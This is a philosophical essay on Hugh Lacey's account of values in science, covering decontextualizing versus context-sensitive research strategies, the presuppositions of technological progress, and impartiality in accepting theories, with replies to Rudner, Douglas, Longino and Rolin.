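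Both outlooks still favour decontextualizing research over context-sensitive research in most of the cases Lacey discusses. A new crop variety or drug can be patented and sold, while advice about housing or how to arrange a farm usually can't. But if decontextualizing strategies now dominate mainly because of profit, the value placed on control may explain their dominance less well than Lacey usually suggests.

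### Scientists who do not aim at control

The circuit does not depend on individual scientists wanting control. Some who do basic research regard any application as a welcome accident that helps to pay for their work, while others expect basic research to be useful eventually, without knowing how. Lacey cites the historian Peter Galison on quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles that persists even when they are far apart. For about eighty years the subject seemed as remote from application as physics could be, until governments and companies became interested in using it for computing. Supporters of technological progress can therefore fund research with no practical aim, confident that much of it will prove useful.

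Some critics nevertheless objected that Lacey had failed to recognise the significance of basic science, and he set out to rebut them in *Roles For Values In Scientific Activities* (Lacey 2018). His distinction between individual motives and institutional support answers the charge that he reduces all science to engineering, but it also makes his explanation hard to test. If applied research fits the circuit because it is useful, and basic research fits because it may become useful, it is unclear what decontextualizing research would not fit.

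Astronomy is a good test of Lacey's claim that a wish for control sustains research under decontextualizing strategies, because astronomers do not expect to control galaxies. Lacey could reply that his 2014 list includes new powers to observe and measure as part of the human capacity for control, and that telescopes provide these powers. But "control" would then cover almost any research that uses advanced instruments, and the claim would tell us very little.

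### The ambiguity of "control of nature"

Lacey traces the outlook to the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who connected scientific research with the domination of nature at the beginning of modern science. Lacey distinguishes a Baconian objective, increasing our power over natural objects, from a Cartesian one, gaining comprehensive understanding of the world. According to the interpretation of modern science that he criticises, decontextualizing strategies are the key to achieving both.

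Finding the idea in Bacon does not show that it guided the people who developed mechanics and chemistry. If practical uses remained distant until the mid-nineteenth century, applications can't have done much to sustain the strategies for the first two hundred years. The hope of control would have had to sustain them instead, as successful products do now, and historians would need to show that this hope influenced what researchers and their patrons chose.

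Lacey conceded in 2020 that the term "control" is unclear. In general, he says, we control an object when we deliberately and successfully subject it to our power and use it for our own ends. This excludes some intentional dealings with nature. Fernandez describes Lacey's contrast between control and relations of reciprocity or respect, in which people value natural objects for more than their usefulness. Lacey also contrasts control, which changes the environment when it succeeds, with adaptation, which requires the environment to stay fairly constant.

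It is also unclear who gains control when innovation increases the human capacity for it. The claim could mean that everyone's capacity grows, or that some people's capacity grows while others lose theirs. Lacey thinks the experience of industrial societies supports the second reading, because many complex technologies in factories, transport and agriculture work only if some people control large numbers of others. A factory owner who installs an assembly line gains power over materials, but the workers may have less say than before over how they use those materials. Fernandez compares this with the argument of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who also linked the domination of nature with the domination of people.

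Greater control over particular objects can also leave us with less control over what happens to us. Lacey attributes this to the unintended effects of our interventions. An engineer who designs a power station controls the production of electricity, and her theory explains why the station works. But the station also affects the climate and the life of the region, and the theory was never meant to predict those effects. Lacey thinks the accumulated side effects of such technologies have contributed to the present climate, health and food crises.

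Lacey also distinguishes two kinds of control, and this distinction matters most for the circuit. One is the manipulation of objects, as in an experiment. The other is the control that a company or an army gains by appropriating a product for its own purposes. A firm that makes a vaccine needs the first kind, but holding the patent gives it the second. The distinction creates a difficulty for his explanation. If control means experimental manipulation, it is very closely connected with decontextualizing strategies, but an interest in it is hard to separate from an interest in doing experiments at all. If it means the power of owners, it readily explains who gets funded, but its connection with the strategies is looser, since an owner has reason to pay for any knowledge that serves her, including a context-sensitive study of what her customers do at home.

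### Other explanations of the dominance

Lacey thinks the fruitfulness of decontextualizing strategies only partly explains their dominance. It explains why scientists use them on a large scale, but not why they neglect or dismiss other approaches. Similarly, a drug's success explains why doctors prescribe it widely, but not why they would refuse to test another one. Lacey and Mariconda add that nearly everyone values some applications in medicine, agriculture and communications, which explains the broad interest in such research. They argue that other approaches are excluded because decontextualizing strategies and the values of technological progress reinforce each other, and because these values and those of the market are strong in present institutions.

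Kuhn explains the exclusion of other strategies without mentioning control. On his account, a fruitful strategy deserves a field's whole allegiance until it persistently fails to explain some phenomena, so scientists who ignore other strategies are sensibly concentrating their efforts. As Lacey presents him, Kuhn treated technological uses as consequences of research, not as reasons for choosing a method.

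Lacey replies that a strategy can have limits and still never run out of discoveries. A mathematician could study even numbers for ever without meeting an odd one. Similarly, virologists could keep finding new facts about viruses and never meet an anomaly that forced them to study housing. Lacey therefore thinks that researchers have to identify possibilities under other strategies before anyone can say where the limits of the present ones lie. This is a good objection to relying on anomalies alone, but it doesn't refute Kuhn's historical explanation. Scientists may have concentrated on one kind of strategy because they believed this was the best way to make progress, even if doing so kept them from seeing some of that strategy's limits.

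Another explanation is the metaphysical belief, held by many scientists, that underlying structure and law can in principle explain everything. If so, the context of a phenomenon is only further structure that nobody has yet analysed, and studying it requires no separate strategies. A more careful version holds that social and ecological possibilities supervene on physical ones, meaning that the former cannot differ unless the latter do. Lacey knows of no compelling argument for this. Even if it is true, he says, the relevant physical facts may be too complex and too variable from place to place for people to identify, in which case researchers would still have to study farms as social and ecological systems.

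He adds that believers in this metaphysics usually base it on the past success of decontextualizing research, so they cannot use it to show that such research will eventually cover everything. But a belief can explain what people do even if it is poorly supported. A physicist who is sure that everything reduces to particles has a reason to ignore context, whether or not she cares about control. Lacey thinks the metaphysics and the values of technological progress also reinforce each other, which would make their separate effects hard to measure.

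The Belgian philosopher Jean Ladrière, whom Fernandez compares with Lacey, emphasised the form of scientific models. He argued that scientists begin with a conception of what there is, often taken from mathematics and logic, and that the more this conception concerns operations, the more effectively it guides action. Fernandez presents the two accounts as close, but Ladrière's suggests that mathematical modelling could produce knowledge useful for control even if nobody had adopted it for that purpose.

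Some evidence could help decide between these explanations. Lacey proposes adequately supporting neglected strategies in areas where they have shown promise, then seeing whether they are fruitful. If they failed repeatedly, Kuhn's explanation would be much more plausible. If they succeeded, that would show the neglect had been a mistake, but not what caused it, because the people who withheld support might honestly have expected the strategies to fail.

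To find the cause, historians would have to look at decisions about which research to support. The most useful cases are those in which researchers using a context-sensitive strategy already had well-confirmed results when they sought further support. If funders and referees judged these proposals by their results, whatever values the work served, Kuhn would have the better explanation. If they rejected proposals because the results did not lead to technological products, Lacey would. Lacey and Mariconda say this happened to agroecology, a claim that the history of crop research can test. Comparing companies with public bodies would help show whether profit or the value placed on control was responsible. If reviewers with no commercial interest rejected context-sensitive work as unscientific even where it was useful, that would suggest the cause was metaphysics or scientists' training.

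An inquiry into why decontextualizing strategies dominate would have to be context-sensitive, because it would study people's intentions, institutions and values. Lacey and Mariconda conclude that anyone who restricts science to decontextualizing strategies has no scientific way to explain why these strategies dominate.

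## Whether that dominance can be justified

Even a correct explanation of why scientists rely almost exclusively on decontextualizing strategies would not settle whether they should. Lacey notes that someone who asks why institutions give this research priority may want to know the cause or the justification. A country may have built motorways instead of railways because car makers lobbied for them, and the motorways may still have been the better choice. Likewise, the circuit that sustains decontextualizing research neither discredits nor justifies its dominance.

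In Lacey's view, justifying this dominance requires good reasons for holding the values of technological progress. It isn't enough that many people hold them or that powerful institutions embody them. Lacey and Mariconda add that the reasons must support embodying these values widely, even at the expense of other outlooks.

### Two definitions of scientific research

Scientists who treat decontextualization as part of the definition of science would see nothing to justify. Lacey and Mariconda spell out that definition and offer a rival one. Both definitions describe scientific research as systematic empirical investigation that answers to impartiality and covers an ever wider range of phenomena, often with practical uses in mind. They differ over strategies:

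- On the broad definition, researchers may use any strategies suited to gaining knowledge of the phenomena they study.
- On the narrow definition, researchers may use only decontextualizing strategies.

The broad definition also requires neutrality, meaning that research should serve every value outlook as far as possible. The narrow definition excludes, for example, a study of why people without sick pay go to work with influenza.

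Lacey and Mariconda object that relying only on decontextualizing strategies conflicts with comprehensiveness, the ideal that scientists can in principle investigate any phenomenon. A defender could answer that decontextualizing research can investigate every phenomenon because everything has some underlying structure. In *Tecnociência comercialmente orientada ou investigação multiestratégica?*, Lacey (2014) accepts that these strategies suffice for studying the underlying structure of all phenomena, but denies that they can address every aspect of them. For example, a virologist can study the infection in every influenza patient without learning why any of them went to work. The objection therefore works only if comprehensiveness covers the aspects that matter in everyday life, as Lacey and Mariconda intend.

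They concede that anyone may stipulate the narrow definition without contradiction. But anyone who does so must give up comprehensiveness and admit that science, so defined, can't assess what its applications mean for people or give reliable guidance on policy about them.

Lacey and Mariconda's position, strategic pluralism, keeps decontextualizing strategies central to science. Context-sensitive research usually draws on the results of these strategies, as when a public health study relies on knowledge of the virus that causes a disease. Lacey and Mariconda expect that supporting both kinds of research would probably leave less money for decontextualizing research and force new decisions about priorities. Caruana (2005), in *Review of Hugh Lacey, Is Science Value Free?*, finds Lacey's argument convincing. He considers it original in claiming that researchers can adopt other strategies without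 giving up intersubjective data, which different observers can check.

### What the values of technological progress presuppose

Evidence bears on these values as it does on any others. Suppose research confirmed that spreading new technology into ever more areas of life had caused extensive suffering and failed to serve many people's interests. Someone who accepted this finding and still valued the spread of technology would not contradict herself logically, but Lacey calls her position a "practical" contradiction. She could escape it only by pointing to some further fact, such as that every alternative would be worse.

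Lacey and Mariconda list four presuppositions of holding the values of technological progress:

1. Control is a characteristically human stance towards natural objects. Research and technological projects that increase our control are primary ways in which modern people express themselves and develop virtues such as creativity, initiative and rationality.
2. Technological innovation contributes to the well-being of people in general, and so serves every value outlook.
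3. Technical solutions can be found for virtually all problems, including those that technology itself causes, and many serious problems have no other source of solutions.
4. Value outlooks that don't include the values of technological progress, along with those of capital and the market, have no significant prospects in the foreseeable future.

Lacey left the claim about control off his 2012 list, but his 2020 list had eight items and he treated that claim as the most fundamental. This variation does little to weaken the argument, which requires only that the values depend on some factual claims of this kind.

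Anthropologists and historians could investigate the claim about control by studying how people in different societies deal with nature. Lacey says many cultures subordinate control to stances such as respect, cultivation, conservation and adaptation. *Neutralidade da ciência, desencantamento do mundo e controle da natureza* proposes self-control as a further alternative. For example, people short of electricity might reduce their demand before damming another river.

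Such findings would not settle the matter, because a defender could say that societies which subordinate control have yet to develop their full human capacities. Lacey admits that the claim about control is bound up with views about human nature and rationality, which makes it hard to say what data would count as evidence. In his 2014 paper on technoscience, he wrote that the claim doesn't state a fact at all, because it is inseparable from holding the values. This conflicts with his and Mariconda's statement, in the same journal issue, that all the presuppositions are open to empirical investigation. The claim is better understood as partly evaluative, so evidence can weaken it but cannot test it outright.

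The claim about benefits is easier to test, provided that researchers look at who benefits. A rise in average income would not be enough to support it. If they were studying a dam, they would have to follow the people it displaced as well as those who used its electricity, and compare how each group fared with how it would have fared under another plan. In his interview with Peruzzo Júnior, Lacey says that new technology has often disrupted the lives of poor people and caused them great suffering.

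Oliveira (2000), in *A epistemologia engajada de Hugh Lacey II*, quotes a stronger claim from Lacey's book, that these values can be embodied only in an economic order that inherently has bad consequences, such as ecological devastation or unacceptable inequality. Evidence of past harm can't establish this, since a different order might distribute the same technology more fairly.

Lacey also finds a tension between the claims about control and benefits. If exercising control is essential to everyone's well-being, and new technology gives some people more control by taking it from others, then the technology doesn't benefit everyone.

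The claim about technical solutions has two parts. The first is that solutions will be found, with no date given, so a failure to find one so far doesn't refute it. Research could still make it less credible by showing that side effects accumulate faster than engineers can deal with them, or that they result from economic arrangements that no device will change. The second is that many serious problems can be solved only by technical means. To test this, researchers would have to compare technical solutions with others, for instance by studying vaccination in some towns and sick pay and better housing in similar ones. If nobody has tried the housing and sick pay, Lacey says, the lack of evidence for them doesn't count against them. He accepts that the climate crisis calls for new green technologies, but not that they will be enough.

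The last presupposition would be false if it meant that everyone already holds the values of technological progress, because some groups put social justice, democratic participation and sustainability ahead of them. Its claim about the future is harder to test. Researchers could find out whether communities that live by other values last, and whether those that fail do so because of their own shortcomings or outside pressure. If, as Lacey says, supporters of technological progress back efforts to undermine such communities, the claim is partly self-fulfilling. Oliveira shares Lacey's opposition to capitalism but doubts that popular movements can replace it without an alternative conception of socialism.

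Lacey has been cautious in judging the presuppositions. In 2012 he used the case of crop research to suggest that the evidence might count against all of them. In 2020 he did not weigh the evidence, and said that someone would first have to resolve the ambiguities of "control". Tula Molina (2018) contrasts him with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Feyerabend's political argument started from the absence of universal evidence, whereas Lacey tries to use the available evidence against the claims that legitimise technoscience. So far he has made a better case for testing these claims than for rejecting them.

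### The dilemma

According to Lacey and Mariconda, people who accept the narrow definition cannot do this testing. Their argument has six steps:

1. Scientists can justify relying almost exclusively on decontextualizing strategies only if there are good reasons for holding the values of technological progress.
2. Whether there are such reasons depends on whether claims like the four presuppositions are true.
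3. These claims concern social and historical facts, and stating them takes words such as "benefit", "suffering" and "risk", which describe and evaluate at the same time.
4. Decontextualizing strategies exclude such words and ignore social settings, so research can test the claims only if it includes some context-sensitive strategies.
5. Anyone who accepts the narrow definition therefore has no scientific evidence for the claims, and holds to exclusive reliance dogmatically or by stipulation.
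6. Anyone who accepts the results of context-sensitive research as scientific evidence has given up the narrow definition.

Lacey sees a "hint of paradox" in this, since testing the case for decontextualizing research requires context-sensitive research. The argument doesn't predict the results. The tests might show that decontextualizing research deserves priority in some fields, but context-sensitive research would have helped to show this.

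Step 1 assumes that only these values could justify exclusive reliance. Some people value basic science for its own sake, as a cultural achievement that develops mathematical creativity and experimental skill, and Lacey thinks that probably every viable outlook values it. This is a reason to support basic science, but it doesn't justify excluding context-sensitive research, which also produces understanding. Lacey allows that the metaphysical belief that underlying structure explains everything might also justify exclusive reliance, if there were a sound independent argument for that belief.

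People also support these values on grounds other than the four presuppositions in step 2. Some hold them for the sake of economic growth, and so rely on claims that growth is essential to well-being and that neoliberal policies have no viable alternative. Lacey also mentions post-humanists, who care more about developing intelligence than about human welfare, and who may think that global warming has no solution. Both positions also rest on claims that people can investigate empirically, so a more general version of step 2 still holds.

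Step 4 is consistent with economists using statistics to test claims about benefits, because Lacey's definition allows context-sensitive data to be quantitative. An economist who estimates how a new drug affected child deaths in richer and poorer districts, for example, is doing context-sensitive research, because districts and incomes belong to a social setting. The definition makes the step hard to deny, but it also makes the conclusion less radical, since much ordinary economics already counts as the kind of research Lacey wants.

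This suggests that social scientists may already be doing the testing. Economists, historians and sociologists have long studied how new technology affects wages, health and communities. They have also studied the dominance itself. Garcia's *Sobre os obstáculos sociais ao desenvolvimento histórico da razão*, for example, sets Lacey's model beside a sociological account of why knowledge for technical control predominates. A defender could therefore propose that natural scientists decontextualize while social scientists test the presuppositions.

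Lacey and Mariconda reply that we can't draw a clear line between the natural and social sciences. Researchers need both kinds of strategy to find out what years of single-crop farming and regular pesticide use do to soil fertility. Under a strict division of labour, such questions could go unstudied. They add that the dominant scientific institutions have little interest in testing the presuppositions and provide little money for it. They give no figures, and researchers elsewhere may do more of this work than they suggest. So the dilemma defeats strict exclusivity, which few people would defend for science as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the testing remains undone.

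The move in step 5 from "no scientific evidence" to "dogmatic" also needs defending. A physicist might use "science" narrowly and still learn about the effects of technology from historians, whose work she respects but doesn't call science. She would then have evidence for her views.

Whether the physicist disagrees with Lacey depends on how much weight she gives the historians' results. Lacey reports that critics often dismiss claims about the risks of new technology for lacking the credentials of "sound science", by which they mean decontextualizing research. He contrasts this with a 2010 definition from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which requires transparency, verifiability, reproducibility and access to data, but not decontextualization. If the physicist thinks the historians' results should count equally in policy, she and Lacey differ only over a word. If she thinks they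 should count for less because they are not decontextualized, the dilemma applies to her, because she needs results of the same kind to justify discounting them.

### Whether complex models could absorb context

Lacey and Mariconda attribute a more ambitious defence to people who hold the narrow definition. These people expect future decontextualizing strategies to treat context as one more kind of complexity. Lacey and Mariconda admit that this expectation contradicts no available data and preserves comprehensiveness as a distant goal. But they call it metaphysical, a modern form of materialism, because no research has established it. They conclude that it gives nobody a good reason to reject results confirmed under context-sensitive strategies.

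The reply depends on separating materialism from decontextualizing strategies. In *Is Science Value Free?*, a 2006 review of Lacey's book, Van Hoorn describes the strategies as roughly physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical. But Lacey holds that research under these strategies neither presupposes materialist metaphysics nor establishes it.

Calling it metaphysical to expect that decontextualizing strategies will eventually explain every phenomenon doesn't show that the expectation is false, and the belief that some phenomena will always be beyond them is no better established. Lacey and Mariconda sometimes write as though they had established it, saying that these strategies lack the resources to study phenomena whose identity depends on context. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that other strategies can now answer some questions that decontextualizing ones can't.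 For example, a health ministry that must decide this winter how to reach people who avoid clinics can't wait for a theory that may take a century to develop.

It is also unclear what would count as absorbing context. Suppose modellers predicted an epidemic accurately by simulating households, wages and people's reasons for going to work while ill. If the model described the wages and reasons in those terms, the modellers would have adopted a context-sensitive strategy, however mathematical their work was. Decontextualizing strategies would have absorbed the context only if the modellers could replace those terms with physical structures and laws without losing any of the explanation.

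In the interview with Peruzzo Júnior, Lacey uses ecological devastation to show what such a replacement would leave out. The same sort of underlying structures and laws explain what happens in a landscape before and after a new technology devastates it. In a completely decontextualized picture of the world, only the arrangement of things has changed, because its theories cannot use the term "ecologically devastated". Even if the devastation consists in the new arrangement, as a materialist may reply, somebody has to say which arrangements count as devastation, and decontextualizing theories have no terms for saying so.

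### Whether untried strategies deserve support

Decontextualizing strategies have a far better record than their rivals, and Lacey doesn't deny it. Oliveira reports that Lacey admits the alternatives are at an early stage and that the nature of the world may prevent them from ever becoming as fruitful. Lacey replies that nobody will know without trying them. Oliveira thinks the attempt is worthwhile because modern science and the society around it have failed to overcome problems they created. He adds that decontextualizing strategies had no guarantee of success at the start of the scientific revolution either.

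This is a good argument for a trial, but it doesn't show how large the trial should be. It also doesn't rule out that some approaches are poorly funded because they are unpromising. By 2014 Lacey and Mariconda had gone further and said that some context-sensitive strategies, including agroecology's, had already proved fruitful.

The demand for comparable fruitfulness is open to question. A study of why parents in one city refuse vaccines won't produce laws that hold throughout the universe, as physics has, but it may still be the best way to understand those parents. Lacey's test of fruitfulness doesn't require a strategy to match the record of physics. This is reasonable as long as the strategy's supporters say in advance what they expect to discover, because otherwise they could call almost any result a success.

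### Whether valuing control takes sides

Lacey accepts that control over natural objects helps people achieve almost any aim, from ending hunger to protecting forests, because all human beings have material needs. Valuing control may therefore not seem to favour any particular outlook, but Lacey considers it partisan to refuse to subordinate control to other values. Oliveira likewise stresses that Lacey criticises the central place of control in modern societies, not control itself. Caruana describes the research Lacey favours, which starts from the well-being of local communities, as seeking control of nature for the sake of higher values.

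This answers the objection and also removes a possible defence of relying exclusively on decontextualizing strategies. If control is valuable because it serves other aims, people have reason to use these strategies wherever control is the best means to those aims, and to consider other strategies where it may not be.

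## Accepting theories, and the objections to impartiality

Lacey can safely give social values a part in the choice of strategies only if they have none in judging the results, and the rule that keeps them out is impartiality. Reis (2021), in *Valores na ciência*, states it in the form that Lacey and Mariconda gave it in 2014. Scientists correctly accept a theory T as established for a domain of phenomena D if and only if:

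1. T manifests the cognitive values to a high degree, and to a higher degree than its rivals do;
2. T does so in the light of relevant and sufficient data from observations of phenomena in D;
3. the data come from a rigorous programme of research that also tests competing hypotheses about D.

"High" here means high enough that nobody could justify demanding more research on D. As Reis points out, scientists who follow the rule may still be wrong, and it gives them no procedure for calculating the answer. Kuhn and others have noted that reasonable scientists can also disagree about how to rank the cognitive values and how much of each is enough.

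Lacey (1997), in *The Constitutive Values of Science*, says that when the cognitive values don't settle which theory is best, scientists must leave the question open. If they accept one of the theories anyway, a social value has probably helped them choose it.

### Why acceptance is always for a domain

Newton's mechanics shows why the rule mentions a domain. Physicists still rely on the theory for cannonballs and most planets. They do not accept it for particles moving close to the speed of light, or for the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly each century in a way that general relativity explains and Newton's theory does not. Success with cannonballs was a good reason to try the theory on Mercury but no reason to regard it as established there. Reis concludes that scientists can never impartially accept a theory as universal, though they can use a theory to guide research in new domains.

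The example also shows a gap in the rule. General relativity applies to cannonballs too, and its predictions about them differ from Newton's by far too little to measure. In his 1999 paper on principles, Lacey adds that scientists should reject a theory if and only if they have accepted another that is inconsistent with it. Read literally, this means rejecting Newton's theory even for cannonballs. To avoid this, the accepted claim has to be that cannonballs move as Newton's theory predicts to within a stated accuracy, a claim consistent with general relativity.

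Lacey says that a way of describing things can also mark out a domain. In his example, Newton's mechanics explains an arrow's flight from the bow to the target, but not why the archer chose that target. Better measurements would not help, because the theory describes the arrow only as a body with a mass and a velocity. So accepting the theory for the arrow's flight means accepting nothing about the arrow's use in hunting or war.

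On Lacey's account, social values can explain how a theory came to be established without being grounds for accepting it. In the eighteenth century, for example, the British government offered rewards for a way of finding longitude at sea. One method relied on predicting the Moon's position, so astronomers had a practical reason to work out the Moon's motion from Newton's theory in great detail. They might have taken much longer without the rewards. But their evidence for the theory was that its predictions agreed with observations of the Moon, and that agreement did not depend on whether sailors used the predictions.

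### Adopting, holding and endorsing

In 1997 Lacey listed five things that people mean by "accepting" a theory. They may be entertaining it provisionally, committing themselves to research based on it, judging it better confirmed than the available rivals, judging it part of established knowledge, or applying it in practice. He applied impartiality only to judging a theory part of established knowledge. His later work distinguishes three attitudes:

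- **Adopting** a theory is choosing to work on it. (This differs from adopting a strategy.)
- **Holding** a claim is judging that it belongs to established knowledge, so that nobody needs to investigate further to confirm it.
- **Endorsing** a claim is judging the evidence for it strong enough that nobody should object to acting on it for lack of evidence.

Chau gives the example of physicists who might have adopted relativity before they had enough evidence to hold it, because it extended to phenomena that Newton's theory left unexplained. Social values can also be a proper reason for adopting a theory, for instance when research based on it promises to help a cause the researcher supports.

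People can endorse a claim without holding it. Health officials in an epidemic may recommend a cheap and fairly safe treatment after one encouraging trial, because people would die while they waited for more evidence. Chau adds that researchers may choose a quicker and less accurate method when someone has to act soon. Since endorsing a claim involves weighing the consequences of a mistake, it always involves social values. Lacey says that scientists have no special competence in judging these values, and Reis infers that a scientist speaks with less authority when she endorses a claim than when she holds it.

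Lacey thinks that anyone who holds a claim is committed to endorsing it. As Chau explains, scientists can hold a claim only if they have tested it by the highest recognised standards and so know of no way to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Anyone who still considers the claim too uncertain to act on must therefore think it could be tested better, and so is disputing that it is established. Chau's example is the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would create a catastrophic black hole. He thinks the existing standards of evidence were good enough to dismiss the fear, despite the stakes, but that if a critic had devised a specific new test, the physicists should have run it and perhaps admitted that they had reached their conclusion too soon.

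As Chau recognises, the CERN example is awkward for Lacey, because whenever someone invents a better test he has to say either that scientists had not properly accepted the theory or that they no longer do. Chau suggests instead that scientists never finally accept theories, but judge at a given time that the evidence makes one theory much more probable than any recognised alternative. Social values would still have no part in that judgment.

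### The cost of error

The distinction between holding and endorsing is Lacey's main defence against an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner published in 1953. Reis sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. Scientists must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
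4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, in ethical terms, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make ethical value judgments.

Rudner's example was the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would want very strong evidence before accepting it, because a mistake could kill people.

Philosophers objected to step 4 long before Lacey's later papers. McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, called Rudner's notion of acceptance "dangerously ambiguous", because it meant approving a hypothesis as a basis for action. A doctor deciding whether to give a possibly toxic drug to a dying patient has to think about life and death, but McMullin thought that the value of the patient's life had no bearing on the narrower question of whether the drug would be toxic for that patient.

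Richard Jeffrey objected to step 1 in 1956. He argued that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, since they can report how probable the evidence makes each one and let others decide what to do. Rudner's answer was that scientists would still have to accept the probability they reported. Chau thinks this answer is confused, because more tests would change the probability of the hypothesis rather than make the old figure more certain. But he grants that it is still reasonable to ask whether the evidence behind the figure is reliable.

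Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument with a case in which the evidence itself was in question. She examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats, and found that the researchers had to make three decisions under uncertainty:

- They had to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects.
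- They had to decide which samples of rat liver contained tumours. Anyone who counts the doubtful samples as tumours is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it.
- They had to choose a model for interpreting the results, and in particular whether to assume that there is a dose below which dioxins do not cause cancer.

Douglas argues that the researchers should have considered the social consequences of each kind of error when making these decisions. She distinguishes a direct role for values, in which a value is itself a reason for accepting a claim, from an indirect role, in which it helps determine how much evidence is enough. She permits only the indirect role in judging empirical claims.

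Reis quotes a 2015 note in which Lacey says he adapted much of his account of endorsing from Douglas, but that he applies her claims about acceptance in general only to endorsing. Douglas complains that Lacey defines acceptance only by whether a theory needs more research, and ignores practical questions such as whether to base decisions on it. Chau answers that Lacey deals with those questions under endorsing, and thinks the two views largely agree.

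This is a good answer to Rudner. Step 4 is true of endorsing, but the standard for holding doesn't depend on how harmful an error would be. Lacey's test is whether further work would only repeat what others have already repeated many times. It is a weaker answer to the dioxin case. A pathologist who examines a doubtful liver sample is producing data, not holding or endorsing a claim about dioxins. If the danger of overlooking a hazard legitimately influences how she classifies the sample, then social values have affected the evidence that everyone else will use, including those who want to hold a claim impartially.

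Lacey could reply that she should record doubtful samples as doubtful, and that scientists may hold a claim about dioxins only if it survives whichever way they count those samples. An adviser to a regulator could then count them in the more cautious way. This would preserve the rule, but few claims about toxic substances would pass such a test quickly, so most of what scientists tell regulators would be endorsements. Reis values impartiality because it gives established knowledge its authority, and scientists' advice would often lack that authority when governments most want it.

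Lacey and Douglas might well give a regulator the same advice, but they disagree about whether there is any kind of acceptance to which the consequences of error are irrelevant. Lacey's best examples are claims such as that atoms exist, for which nobody would ask for another test even if a great deal depended on the answer.

### Whether cognitive values are really cognitive

Impartiality also depends on distinguishing cognitive values from social ones. Douglas thinks that Lacey allows even cognitive values too much influence. She treats internal consistency and predictive success as minimum conditions for an acceptable theory. She says that other virtues, such as simplicity or explanatory power, do not make a theory more likely to be true, so scientists should not count them as reasons for accepting it.

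Chau replies, following the philosopher Larry Laudan, that a true theory can still be a bad one because we learn so little from it. He also argues that Douglas's position is unstable. She says that scientists should care about simplicity and breadth because they find the mistakes in simple, broad theories sooner, which sounds like a reason to prefer those theories. But she doubted whether these qualities show that a theory is established. If two theories fit all the data equally well, scientists have a good reason to work with the simpler one, but it is hard to see why they should claim to know that it is correct. Lacey avoids this case by leaving simplicity off his list of cognitive values, but he keeps explanatory power, so Douglas's doubt still applies to part of his rule.

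The philosopher Helen Longino makes a more radical objection, which Chau discusses at length. In outline:

1. Data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, so scientists also need shared standards for choosing between theories.
2. Standards that people usually regard as purely cognitive can help to preserve social bias.
3. Other standards, which feminists have political reasons to prefer, can also guide scientists to good theories.
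4. Therefore nobody can sharply separate cognitive values from social ones.

For step 2, Longino points out that if the accepted theories are sexist, requiring consistency with them favours more sexist theories. Preferring simplicity can lead medical researchers to treat the male body as the standard human body, and so to develop treatments that suit men. For step 3, she proposes standards such as novelty, recognition of different basic kinds of thing, and complexity of relationship, which means preferring theories that describe interaction over those that describe one-way causes. Her example is human fertilisation. Older accounts described an active sperm and a passive egg, while more recent ones describe a complex interaction in which both are active.

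Chau answers by distinguishing between being a cognitive value and having cognitive value. Collaboration has cognitive value, because scientists who check each other's work tend to produce more accurate theories, but nobody accepts a theory because many people worked on it. He says the same of complexity of relationship. Scientists should prefer the newer account of fertilisation because it fits the observations better, and if the egg had turned out to be passive, the account's complexity would not have been a reason to accept it. Lacey similarly allowed in 2003 that a methodological rule, and perhaps a way of organising research around certain social values, can have cognitive value by helping to produce or confirm good theories. On this view, Longino's standards are good reasons for adopting a strategy that has scientists look for interactions.

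The reply deals well with novelty and complexity, but it would also demote some of the traditional standards. Consistency with accepted theories is worth having only if scientists were right to accept them. Lacey therefore specifies consistency with *soundly* accepted theories, which in principle rules out the sexist ones. But scientists who don't suspect the bias will still count consistency with sexist theories in favour of new ones.

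Lacey concedes that agreement with data has no precise meaning apart from a strategy, since the strategy determines which data a theory has to fit. Longino is therefore right that no standard works the same way in every context. But that doesn't make agreement with data a social value. Feminist values may lead biologists to observe the egg more closely, but they don't determine what the biologists then see.

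The ranking of cognitive values is harder to defend. If one group of scientists puts breadth first and another puts precision first, the aim of understanding the world may not settle which is right, and social values could decide the choice. Lacey's instruction to leave unsettled questions open covers this case. It implies that scientists can hold a theory only if it beats its rivals on every reasonable ranking. Many well-tested theories do, but some that scientists now treat as established may not.

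### Trust between scientists

Kristina Rolin bases her objection on the way scientists depend on one another. As Reis presents it, her argument is short:

1. When scientists accept results on trust, or accept them collectively as a group, they presuppose moral values.
2. Acceptance of these kinds helps to produce scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore moral values play a part in producing knowledge.

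A scientist in a large collaboration can't repeat every measurement and may never meet the people who made them, so she has to assume that they are competent and honest. Rolin uses the philosopher Daniel Steel's distinction between intrinsically epistemic values, which indicate truth or are required for it, and extrinsically epistemic values, which lead people to act in ways that help them reach it. The presumption that colleagues are honest is extrinsically epistemic, and it is also moral.

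Reis accepts the argument but denies that it conflicts with impartiality, because honesty belongs to people and their relations with each other. No scientist chooses between two theories by asking which is more honest. Impartiality is likewise a virtue of scientific communities, and a community of liars could not achieve it.

This answers Rolin's argument, but trust also causes a practical problem for the rule. Scientists may trust a famous laboratory more than an obscure one, or men more than women, without evidence that those they favour are more reliable. Their prejudices would then influence which data they counted as relevant and sufficient, even if each of them compared the theories fairly. The rule condemns this, because social standing isn't evidence of accuracy, but a scientist reviewing the published data would struggle to detect what her colleagues had ignored.

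### Whether Lacey defends value-free science

Douglas describes Lacey as a defender of value-free science who excludes non-cognitive values from scientific reasoning. Chau considers this a misreading, because Lacey excludes them only from the grounds for accepting theories, and even there social concerns can raise the standards of testing. Chau also notes that the traditional view seeks neutrality by keeping values out of science, while Lacey thinks science will serve people more evenly if a wider variety of values influences the choice of strategies.

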